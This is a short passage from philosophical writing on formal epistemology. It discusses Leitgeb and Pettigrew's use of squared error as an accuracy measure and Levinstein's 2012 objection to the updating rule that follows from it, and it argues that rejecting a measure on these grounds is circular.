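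Leitgeb and Pettigrew had argued for squared error on other grounds and accepted the new updating rule as a consequence. Ben Levinstein replied in 2012 that the rule is irrational and that we should reject squared error for producing it. The panther example gives this reply some support, since a glimpse of something dark is no reason to think a panther twenty times as likely as before. But anyone who rejects a measure of accuracy for this reason is relying on a view they already hold about how to update, so they can't then use the measure they choose as independent support for their updating rule.
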